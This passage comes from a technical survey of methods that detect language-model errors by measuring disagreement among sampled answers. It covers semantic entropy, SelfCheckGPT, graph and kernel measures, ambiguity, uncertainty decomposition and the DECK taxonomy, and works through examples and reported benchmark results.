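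The formula leaves out the neutral class, which matters when a sample doesn't mention the fact in question. For example, if the entailment model gives 95% to neutral, 3% to contradiction and 2% to entailment, the contradiction score is 0.60. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, instead uses the contradiction probability with the neutral class included, here 0.03, and scores the whole answer by its worst sentence. Two implementations of SelfCheckGPT can therefore give very different scores to the same text.

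To test their version, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopedia-style passages, mostly about people. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found that 73% contained errors. For each passage, they drew 20 samples at temperature 1. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a score ranks inaccurate sentences first. Random guessing would get about 73.

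| Method | Detecting inaccurate sentences | Correlation with human scores of whole passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's lowest token probability in the sentence | 87.5 | 0.58 |
| Rarest word among the samples | 85.6 | 0.65 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 asked whether each sample supports the sentence | 93.4 | 0.78 |

The second method checks only whether the sentence contains a word that rarely occurs in the samples, without comparing meanings. Its scores still matched human judgments of whole passages better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did. GPT-3.5 gave the best results but required a separate judgment for each pairing of a sentence with a sample. Reducing the number of samples from 20 to 4 lowered GPT-3.5's correlation with human judgments only from 0.78 to 0.76.

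### Allowing degrees of similarity

Sorting answers into groups requires a yes-or-no decision about whether answers such as "1961" and "early 1961" belong together. Graph measures instead treat each answer as a point and link every pair with a weight between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues average the entailment probabilities in the two directions to get this weight. If "early 1961" entails "1961" with probability 1 and the reverse entailment has probability 0, the weight is 0.5.

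The simplest graph measure uses an answer's *degree*, the sum of its weights to all the answers, including itself. With the original ten answers and weights of 0 or 1, each 1961 answer has degree 5, and dividing by ten gives a confidence of 0.5. The corresponding score for the question is one minus the average weight over all 100 ordered pairs, or 0.62. The score is lower than the conflict rate of 0.69 because it includes the ten pairs of an answer with itself.

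Another measure estimates the number of meanings. If $W$ is the matrix of weights and $\mathcal{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, the *graph Laplacian* is

$$L = I - \mathcal{D}^{-1/2} W \mathcal{D}^{-1/2}$$

When all weights are 0 or 1 and the answers form separate groups, $L$ has as many zero eigenvalues as there are groups. Lin and colleagues extend this to intermediate weights by summing $\max(0, 1-\lambda_k)$ over all eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. For the original ten answers, the sum is 3. If two of them are changed to "early 1961", the sum is 3.32, between the three meanings a reader might count and the four that two-way entailment produces.

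A related measure, *eccentricity*, uses the eigenvectors of $L$ to map each answer to a point and measures the points' distances from the centre. *LLM Uncertainty Quantification through Directional Entailment Graph and Claim Level Response Augmentation* (2024) keeps the two directions of entailment separate, because averaging them hides which answer is more specific.

Lin and colleagues compared these measures on LLaMA, Llama 2, OPT and GPT-3.5, mostly with 20 samples per question. The results depended more on how similarity was measured (by entailment, contradiction or shared words) than on whether disagreement was calculated from degree, eigenvalues or eccentricity. On TriviaQA, LLaMA 13B's accuracy was 62% across all questions and about 90% on the half with the lowest degree-based disagreement.

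Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, generalise semantic entropy in a similar way. They point out that grouping separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". Their method starts with a *kernel*, a matrix of similarities between the answers that has no negative eigenvalues, and scales it so that its diagonal sums to 1. The score is the entropy of the eigenvalues:

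$$-\sum_k \lambda_k \ln \lambda_k$$

If the similarities in the railway bridge example are all 0 or 1, the non-zero eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the score is 1.03, the same as semantic entropy. If two answers say "early 1961" and have a similarity of 0.5 to the plain "1961" answers, the score is 1.30, slightly less than the 1.37 from strict grouping.

Nikitin and colleagues use the entailment model's outputs to link the answers in a graph. They then apply a *heat kernel*, which spreads similarity along the links, so two answers can count as related because both resemble a third. They reported improvements over semantic entropy across 60 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

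A kernel's sensitivity to contradictions depends on how it measures similarity. Nikitin and colleagues note that their notion of similarity can include relatedness between opposites. Such a kernel could treat two contradictory answers as similar and so lower the disagreement score.

### The founding experiments

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy and tested it on OPT, a family of open models. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, and CoQA, where it answers from a supplied passage. They counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words in the same order with the reference answer. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA.

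The number of groups alone helps predict whether the model is wrong. Ten sampled answers to a TriviaQA question had 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, and the count reached an AUROC of 0.79. On CoQA the averages were closer, at 1.77 and 1.27, and the AUROC was only 0.66. The count doesn't reflect how the answers are distributed among the groups, so a 9–1 split scores the same as a 5–5 split.

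In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues published a larger test in *Nature*, with six models (three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral 7B Instruct) and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and school mathematics. For each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, they used 400 test questions and drew ten sentence-length answers per question at temperature 1. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment between these answers. They also drew one answer per question at temperature 0.1 and used GPT-4 to compare it with the reference answer.

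| Score | Mean AUROC over 30 combinations |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy and the ungrouped entropy use the same samples, so the difference of about 0.10 comes from comparing meanings. The P(True) prompt in this experiment also showed the model its ten sampled answers, so P(True) is not a single-answer score here. The model therefore had access to the disagreement but used it less effectively than the explicit calculation did.

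Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, their term for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named the G12C mutation of the KRAS protein and sometimes wrongly named G12D. The AUROC covers all wrong answers, including those the model gives every time, so it probably understates how well the method detects the varying ones. The result is strong evidence for 2023 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but it may not hold for much more accurate models.

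### Answer instability

When answers are numbers or letters, one can measure disagreement without an entailment model. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) extract the final answer from each sample, treat equal values such as 26 and 26.00 as the same, and compute the entropy of the resulting counts. They call this *answer instability*. For the railway bridge, it is 1.03, the same as the counting version of semantic entropy, if the program extracts only the year.

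They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 130 prompts, sampling five answers to each at temperature 0.7. The prompts were 50 school mathematics problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a checkable rule, such as writing a sentence about the weather without digits. They took the majority answer as the model's answer.

| Five samples | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
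|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| At least one differs | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

AUROC ranged from 0.643 for GPT-4o to 0.799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By task, it was 0.963 on instructions with rules, but only 0.680 on mathematics and 0.656 on multiple choice. For the instructions, the program recorded only whether each sample followed the rule, so two different sentences that both followed it counted as the same answer. An unstable result therefore means that at least one sample broke the rule. Measuring disagreement about whether samples succeeded, as this does, requires a checker that can already test whether an answer is correct.

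Arana and colleagues report that instability did about as well as semantic entropy. However, their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match, which makes the two measures nearly identical by construction. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an entailment model is unnecessary for free-text answers.

They also found that accuracy was the same for every rejection threshold up to 0.5. With five sampled answers, entropy can take only seven values, and the lowest above zero, from a 4–1 split, is just over 0.50. Every threshold in that range therefore rejects the same cases, those with any disagreement.

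Researchers can also use instability to choose which prompts get more computation. Arana and colleagues asked the models to answer again with step-by-step reasoning whenever the samples disagreed, which raised accuracy from 80.6% to 92.3%. Repeating every prompt this way gave 100% accuracy, but repeating only those with disagreement used 22.5% fewer tokens.

These figures imply that the second attempt corrected all 101 errors, including the 40 on which all five samples had agreed. This is surprising because the set includes multiple-choice questions on which the models scored between 60% and 82% on their first attempt, so the result needs replication. Part of the gain comes from the instruction to reason step by step. Arana and colleagues leave it to future work to compare their method with step-by-step reasoning from the start.

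### Temperature

All of these scores depend on the sampling temperature. In the earlier example, a single token leads to a conflicting answer with probability 0.1, so two samples conflict 18% of the time at temperature 1. The rate falls to 2% at temperature 0.5 and rises to 38% at temperature 2. Lin and colleagues note that the scores are uninformative at temperature 0, because the model always gives the same answer. Conflict rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the temperatures match.

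The best temperature for detecting errors is a compromise, because raising it reveals more of the alternative answers but makes the answers less accurate. For OPT on TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues got the highest AUROC at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that the details of sampling made little difference.

They also used *nucleus sampling*, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, in their case 90%. If the most probable token has probability 0.92, this setting excludes every other token at that step, however many samples they draw.

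### Mistakes by the entailment model

Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment test against 300 hand-labelled examples, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even a small error rate is likely to produce a false conflict when many pairs are compared. Suppose all ten answers agree and the test wrongly reports a conflict for 5% of pairs, independently of each other. The expected number of false conflicts among the 45 pairs is 2.25, and the chance of at least one is 90%. Grouping makes fewer comparisons, but with the same error rate it would still split the ten answers 37% of the time.

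In practice, the test's errors are not independent, because one unusually worded answer can cause errors in all nine pairs that include it. A conflict rate of a few percent may therefore come entirely from test errors, and a single reported conflict needs a second check before anyone treats it as a contradiction.

### Too few samples

If a rival answer has probability $q$, the chance that $M$ samples all miss it is $(1-q)^M$.

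| Probability of the rival answer | Missed by 5 samples | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 17% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 0.01 | 95% | 90% | 82% |

If a model gives a different answer with probability 0.1, it takes 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. If the probability is 0.01, it takes 299. When ten samples agree, the other answers could still have a total probability of up to 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). For five samples, the limit is 45%. Some of the 40 unanimous errors that Arana and colleagues found may therefore be cases where the model's answers do vary and more samples would have shown it.

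Small samples also make the counting version of semantic entropy too low on average. Sakai and colleagues computed entropy from groups of eight answers by Qwen3-1.7B and used the Miller–Madow correction, which adds $(K-1)/(2M)$ for $K$ meanings observed in $M$ answers. For the railway bridge this is 2/20, which raises the score from 1.03 to 1.13. The correction is zero when all the sampled answers agree, so it doesn't help when the model could give other answers but none were sampled. The pairwise conflict rate doesn't need this correction, but an estimate from ten answers can still be far off by chance.

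Token probabilities, where available, offer an alternative to drawing more samples. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that with ten samples per TriviaQA question, 30–50% of the short answers from Gemma 3 4B repeated an earlier one. The counting version uses these repetitions to estimate how common each answer is, but if the probability of each text is known, a repeated text adds no information.

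Fadeeva and colleagues use *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step and ends with $M$ different texts. They then compute how much the chosen answer differs from each text, weighted by the text's probability. This estimate has no sampling noise but leaves out every answer not among the $M$ texts. They prove that its expected squared error is smaller than that of an estimate from $M$ random samples whenever the texts have a total probability above $1 - 1/(2\sqrt{M})$, or 0.842 for ten texts. Only 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions met this condition, but beam search can be more accurate even when it isn't met. It also did better on average in their tests on six question sets with Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B.

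## When do different answers not contradict each other?

A disagreement score can be high even when every sampled answer is correct, because answers can differ in meaning without contradicting each other. A tool that treats every difference as a likely error flags these correct answers.

### Where false alarms come from

In the simplest case, the question has several right answers. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) gives the example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, but they have different meanings, so a model whose sampled answers vary among them gets a high semantic entropy.

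An ambiguous question can have a different right answer for each reading. *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Shi, Castellucci and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking who the original artist of "Sound of Silence" is. Dami Im sang a song of that name at the 2016 Eurovision Song Contest, and Simon & Garfunkel recorded a different song with nearly the same title in the 1960s, so both answers are right. "Disturbed", a band that covered the Simon & Garfunkel song in 2015, would be wrong on either reading. If the sampled answers include all three names, some of the disagreement comes from the ambiguous question and some from an error, and their entropy includes both.

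Answers can also differ in detail. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) notes that "August 4, 1961" and "1961" both correctly say when Barack Obama was born. Strict two-way entailment treats them as different answers, as it did with the BSkyB dates. Such differences can be useful, because if the samples agree on the year but not the day, the model can safely give only the year.

On matters of taste, two answers can conflict without either being a mistake, which philosophers call faultless disagreement. If a model names *Revolver* as the best Beatles album in one sample and *Abbey Road* in another, there may be no fact that makes either answer wrong. The rule that at least one of two contradictory answers is false doesn't apply to such cases.

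Questions that mix fact with evaluation are harder to classify. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses a question set that includes "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" and counts both yes and no as correct, because there is evidence for each. This avoids a false alarm but overlooks a fault, since a user who gets an unqualified yes doesn't learn that the matter is contested.

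### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two types. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from the question or the world. Several answers are acceptable, and more knowledge would not reduce them to one. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and better training or a reference book could remove it.

Tomov and colleagues define both mathematically. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over meanings and $p^*$ the true distribution of acceptable answers. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between them, which splits into two terms:

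$$CE(p^*, p) = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{KL(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

$H$ is entropy, and $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's distribution equals the true one and grows as the model's distribution departs from it. Tomov and colleagues estimate $p^*$ from how often each answer appears with the question's subject in a body of text. For the fire triangle, they get 0.35 for heat, 0.36 for fuel and 0.29 for oxygen.

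Suppose a model's answers have exactly these probabilities. Compare it with the model that is unsure when work on the railway bridge began, assuming the right year is 1961.

| | Fire triangle | Railway bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.35, 0.36, 0.29 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Entropy of the model's answers | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 1.09 | 0 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0 | 0.92 |

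The entropies are almost the same, although the first model is never wrong and the second is wrong 60% of the time.

A formula that uses only the model's answer distribution cannot fix this. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for any distribution $p$ over $K$ meanings, one possible true distribution makes the epistemic uncertainty zero and another makes it at least $\ln K$. If the true distribution equals $p$, the divergence is zero. If the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under $p$, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the divergence is at least $\ln K$.

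The same framework explains why entropy works well on ordinary trivia. When a question has only one right answer, the epistemic uncertainty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one, so the epistemic uncertainty is high too. For the railway bridge, the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.92 whichever of the three years is correct.

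When Tomov and colleagues tested existing methods on questions with several right answers, performance fell to near-random. But their definition of epistemic uncertainty requires more than correct answers. If a model always answers "heat" when asked to name one thing a fire needs, it is always right, but its epistemic uncertainty is infinite because it gives no probability to fuel or oxygen. So the result doesn't show that disagreement is useless for finding wrong answers to such questions.

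### How much ambiguity disturbs the scores

The word "aleatoric" also covers situations that need different responses. Tomov and colleagues restrict it to variety in answers that no clarification can remove, whereas Staliūnaitė and colleagues include ambiguous questions. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, distinguish the two. If the model lacks knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline to answer. If several answers are right, it can give any of them. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask what the user means.

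The researchers built 539 sets of three related questions, one for each situation, and tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. One question with several correct answers was "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." On such questions, scores based on token probabilities could beat those based on consistency, because varied answers may all be correct or all be wrong. But when they mixed all three types of question, methods based only on consistency often did best.

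The models rarely asked for clarification of ambiguous questions and usually chose one reading to answer. A model that chooses the same reading every time produces little disagreement, which may be why *MAQA* (2024) found that uncertainty scores lost much more accuracy on questions with several right answers than on ambiguous ones.

Agreement between samples doesn't prove that a question has only one reading, because the model may still give other readings some probability. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen et al., 2023) tested older OpenAI models on number sequences with more than one valid continuation. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 or, under a less obvious rule, with 15. GPT-4's continuation fitted the rule it stated in a separate prompt 82% of the time. text-davinci-003, whose probabilities were available, usually gave the alternative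 correct continuations a higher probability than any incorrect one.

A tool that could identify ambiguous questions could discount disagreement on them. Staliūnaitė and colleagues tried this with a classifier that predicts ambiguity. In one example, a model asked how many levels Pac-Man has can correctly answer 256 (all levels) or 21 (the levels before the difficulty stops rising). For this question, an error predictor that used only semantic entropy estimated a 73.8% chance of error. Adding the ambiguity prediction reduced the estimate to almost zero.

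The gain across whole question sets was smaller, and ambiguity may not explain all of it. The researchers measured it with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting all the wrong ones first. For semantic entropy with Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, the ratio rose from 0.641 to 0.759 with a classifier's predictions of ambiguity, but only to 0.673 with the ambiguity labels it was meant to predict. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest that a graded prediction is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Another explanation is that the classifier, which uses several uncertainty scores as input, also detects signs of error unrelated to ambiguity.

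### Showing the model an earlier answer

The impossibility proof applies to the distribution of answers to one fixed prompt, so it may not rule out a test that changes the prompt. Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues proposed such a test in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024). Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, describe the steps and adapt them to computer programs. The tester samples an answer, adds it to the original prompt, asks again, and checks whether the next answer depends on the one shown.

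If a model has learned that heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers, adding "heat" to the prompt should not change its probabilities. But a model may treat "1958" in the prompt as evidence and repeat it if it hasn't learned when work on the bridge began. Dependence between successive answers should therefore indicate a lack of knowledge.

The measure of dependence is *mutual information*. Let $p(i)$ be the probability that the first answer has meaning $i$, and $q(t \mid i)$ the probability that the next answer has meaning $t$ after the model has seen $i$. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the score is

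$$I = \sum_i \sum_t p(i)\, q(t \mid i)\, \ln \frac{q(t \mid i)}{\bar q(t)}, \qquad \bar q(t) = \sum_j p(j)\, q(t \mid j)$$

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so its entropy is 0.69. If it still splits evenly when either answer is added to the prompt, $I$ is 0. If it repeats the added answer 90% of the time, $I$ is 0.37.

The reasoning can fail when the question is ambiguous, because an earlier answer can reveal which reading the user intends. After seeing "Dami Im", even a model with accurate information may reasonably repeat the name, since it suggests that the question is about the Eurovision song. The score also rises if the model avoids repeating earlier answers. A model that always names the English Civil War faction missing from the earlier answer scores 0.69, the highest possible score for two equally common answers, even though both of its answers are correct.

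Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used the same idea in an earlier test on single tokens, in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They first trained a small model on artificial questions, each with a first digit that showed whether its answer was fixed or changed at random. The model copied an answer from its prompt when the question's answer was fixed, but ignored it when the answer was random. This shows that a language model can learn the behaviour the test relies on.

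Results on real text were modest. Ahdritz and colleagues used the test to predict whether a larger model would be confident about tokens that a small model was uncertain about. With LLaMA 7B as the small model, the test's AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the small model's entropy. With Pythia models, the test's AUROC was only 0.53 to 0.54.

The mutual-information test has also done poorly at detecting errors. Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that its prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3-14B was 0.014 on AmbigQA, a dataset with many ambiguous questions, compared with 0.421 for semantic entropy. It also scored lower on TriviaQA (0.204 compared with 0.641), so ambiguity can't be the only problem. Sharma and David found a similar ranking for programs that GPT-3.5 wrote to solve easy problems, where the correlation with correctness was −0.22 for mutual information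 and −0.56 for semantic entropy. They suggest that their clearly worded problems left little ambiguity for the test to remove.

### Asking a second model for a diagnosis

Entropy doesn't measure the content of the answers, which often shows why they differ. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He et al., 2025) gives the example "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some answers name Robert Borden and add that he served until July, while others name Arthur Meighen and add that he took office in July. A reader can see that the answers have the facts right and that the question is unclear.

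Nan and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 and kept the questions with high entropy. They then used OpenAI's o1-mini to classify the cause of disagreement among each question's ten answers as an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap, or both. In the prompt, they attributed the answers to a person called Tom, because earlier research suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

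The study reports no accuracy for these diagnoses, because there were no reliable labels to compare them with. Instead, the researchers clarified each question, sampled ten new answers, and measured how far the entropy fell. If the diagnoses are right, entropy should fall most for questions diagnosed as ambiguous.

| Questions and model | Ambiguous question | Both | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
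| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is as expected in all four rows, but the differences are small. Clarification should do little for a pure knowledge gap, yet entropy fell by 24% to 52% on the questions diagnosed that way. Either the clarifications contained hints about the answer or many of the diagnoses were wrong. The results support a link between diagnosis and cause, but one too weak to decide automatically whether to ask the user or search for facts.

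Shi and colleagues tested a simpler detector against labels. They had Llama 2 70B list all plausible answers several times, then trained a small classifier on how often each answer appeared. The classifier recognised ambiguous questions with 62% to 71% accuracy on three question sets. Asking the model directly whether a question was ambiguous gave 47% to 54% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

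### Confident answers in opposite directions

Different models can also disagree about whether a question has a definite answer. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) studied this for software that checks whether AI agents follow rules. A program can check the rule "logs are retained for twenty-four months", but deciding whether "the disclosure is adequate" requires judgment. Rhodes had Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B sort individual conditions into these two categories.

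On clear cases, the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Compared with the reference labels, Llama and Sonnet tended to call too many conditions checkable, and GPT-4o and Opus too few. Rhodes argues that this disagreement indicates unreliability, because real ambiguity would have led all the models to give hesitant answers, but their answers were decisive and opposite.

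The decisiveness is weak evidence, because the prompt allowed only the two labels and forbade hedging. A model almost evenly split between them would have looked as decisive as one that was certain.

The opposite errors don't rule out ambiguity either. GPT-4o labeled 41 conditions "checkable" and Llama labeled 145, with 39 conditions on both lists. In 106 of their 108 disagreements, Llama labeled the condition "checkable" and GPT-4o labeled it "judgment". The same pattern would appear if two people ranked a group by height in the same order but used different cutoffs for "tall". If the cutoff in the reference labels fell between the two models' cutoffs, the models' errors would run in opposite directions.

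Rhodes's own test of the instructions also points to ambiguity. A fuller definition with worked examples cut the share of disputed conditions from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for the financial guidance. Rhodes had decided in advance that a drop of more than five percentage points would support the objection that the instructions were unclear. He replies that the new agreement was often wrong, matching the reference labels only 57.7% of the time. But a language model assigned those labels, and replacing the worked examples with equally correct ones raised the match rate to 75.9%. This suggests that part of the boundary depends on convention.

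Other results support Rhodes. On 73 rules for a credit agent, GPT-4o became more permissive than Llama, so neither model applies one fixed standard everywhere. When the wording changed slightly, some models also changed their labels much more often on disputed conditions than on clear ones. The evidence fits a mixture of vague categories and unstable judgments, and Rhodes concedes that some conditions have no true label. His advice not to rely on one model to set the boundary holds whether the categories are vague or the judgments are unstable.

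Sampling one model repeatedly might not reveal these disputes. In a small follow-up, Rhodes had a model extract the facts needed to check 20 conditions, five times each at temperature 1. The stability of its readings was no better than chance at separating checkable conditions from those requiring judgment (AUROC 0.42 to 0.48). Most of the judgment conditions that reached this test got the same reading every time, though the required output format may have suppressed variation.

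## How do methods classify outputs by confidence and disagreement?

Confidence and disagreement scores can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. *The DECK Taxonomy* (Chauhan, 2026) names these combinations and predicts which kind of detector should catch the wrong answers in each.

| Cell | Token confidence | Sampled answers | Detector that should catch the error |
|---|---|---|---|
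| Drift | High | Vary | Consistency score |
| Entrenched | High | Repeat | Independent judge only |
| Confabulation | Low | Vary | Consistency score or token score |
| Knotted | Low | Repeat | Token score |

A consistency score measures how much the sampled answers agree, so a low score means high disagreement. A judge is a language model that reads the question and the answer and rates whether the answer is correct. A judge trained by a different company might not have learned the same mistake as the first model, so it could catch an error that the first model repeats with confidence.

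Drift is the most important cell for finding contradictions because a filter that checks only token confidence lets its answers through. The railway bridge with the uncertain year is an example. The answer's average token probability was 0.92, yet two newly sampled answers conflicted 65.5% of the time. Answers in the Confabulation cell also vary, but their low confidence is already a warning sign.

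Papers define "confabulation" in conflicting ways. Farquhar and colleagues use it for any wrong answer that varies between samples, which covers both the Drift and Confabulation categories here. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for a wrong answer that stays the same whatever the sampling settings.

Drift, where an answer is confident but inconsistent, can occur only with some confidence scores. If the complete text of an answer has a high probability, conflicting answers can't be frequent. Drift therefore requires a less strict score, such as an average over many tokens or the model's own rating of its answer. Knotted answers are consistent but have low confidence. A model that gives the same answer in every sample probably gives that *meaning* a high probability, so the low score usually comes from the many ways to word it. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*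 (2026) notes that token confidence can, in principle, catch a consistently wrong answer this way. But a correct answer with many possible wordings also gets a low score.

### Sorting an answer into a cell

Chauhan's procedure has four steps:

1. Put a set of questions to the model, draw five sampled answers to each at temperature 1, and mark the model's answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference.
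2. Compute several consistency scores and several token scores, and keep the one from each family with the highest AUROC on those questions.
3. Choose a threshold for each of the two scores.
4. Place every answer in a cell according to whether each score reaches its threshold.

Many of the scores match those in an earlier toolkit described in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025). The toolkit's non-contradiction score, for example, is 1 minus an entailment model's estimate of the probability that a sample contradicts the original answer, averaged over both directions and all samples.

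The thresholds come from *Youden's J*. For a threshold $\tau$, a score flags every answer below $\tau$ as a likely error, and

$$J(\tau) = \text{TPR}(\tau) - \text{FPR}(\tau)$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that the score flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of right answers that it flags. The procedure picks the threshold with the highest $J$.

Suppose four wrong answers have consistency scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0, and six right answers have scores of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0. A threshold of 0.6 flags the two wrong answers that score below it and no right ones, so $J$ is 0.50. Raising the threshold to 0.8 flags a third wrong answer and one right answer, and $J$ rises to 0.58. Raising it to 1.0 flags a second right answer but no more wrong ones, and $J$ falls to 0.42, so the best threshold is 0.8.

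The table sorts four invented wrong answers about the railway bridge using that threshold for consistency and a threshold of 0.90 for token confidence. Consistency here is the share of the five samples that do not conflict with the answer.

| Question and answer | Five samples | Consistency | Token confidence | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did work begin? 1958 | 1958, 1961, 1961, 1961, 1964 | 0.2 | 0.92 | Drift |
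| Which firm built it? Harker & Sons | Harker & Sons, five times | 1.0 | 0.97 | Entrenched |
| How many rivets does it have? 41,000 | 18,500, 30,000, 41,000, 52,000, 75,000 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Confabulation |
| Why did it close in 1987? Flood damage | Flood damage, in five different wordings | 1.0 | 0.62 | Knotted |

The cell depends on the threshold as well as the answer. With a token threshold of 0.95, the answer "1958" would move from Drift to Confabulation even though the model had not changed.

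When Chauhan applied the procedure to Llama 3 8B's answers to TriviaQA, the consistency threshold was 0.754 and the confidence threshold was 0.996. The confidence score was P(True), which Chauhan counts as a token score because it uses the probability of the token "true". Even an answer with a P(True) of 0.99 therefore counted as unconfident.

P(True) had the highest AUROC of the token scores in 7 of Chauhan's 12 combinations of model and question set, so the "token confidence" in DECK is often the model's assessment of its own answer. That assessment depends on how the request is phrased. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) repeated the P(True) request with equivalent prompts and found that the new wording alone moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a threshold of 0.8, which would have put each of them in a different DECK cell.

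### How well the scores detect errors

Chauhan tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 500 questions from each of four datasets: TriviaQA, HaluEval, PopQA and SelfAware. PopQA asks about people and things of varying fame, and Chauhan used only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware. Chauhan compared 15 scores, of which six measure consistency, five are based on token probabilities, and four come from judge models (the three tested models and Claude Sonnet 4.6). The table gives the AUROC of the best score in each family on the answerable questions.

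| Questions | Model | Consistency | Token | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.810 | 0.791 | 0.844 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.653 | 0.675 | 0.651 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.655 | 0.670 | 0.627 |
| HaluEval | Llama 3 8B | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.704 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.579 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.571 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| PopQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.770 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.744 |
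| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.787 | 0.686 | 0.728 |

These figures are slightly optimistic, because each is the best of four to six scores on the same questions. Even so, none exceeded 0.582 for GPT-4o or Gemini on HaluEval. A threshold on a score this weak separates right from wrong answers only slightly better than a coin toss, so the cells are a poor guide to errors there.

A judge was the best detector for Llama in all three sets but never for GPT-4o or Gemini. Bouchard and Chauhan had found that judges performed far worse than consistency scores in tests of GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0. On the SVAMP arithmetic problems, for example, the best judge of Gemini 1.0's answers reached 0.51, while the best consistency score reached 0.88. Their judges were the same older models or similar ones, so the results mostly reflect the judge model's level of knowledge.

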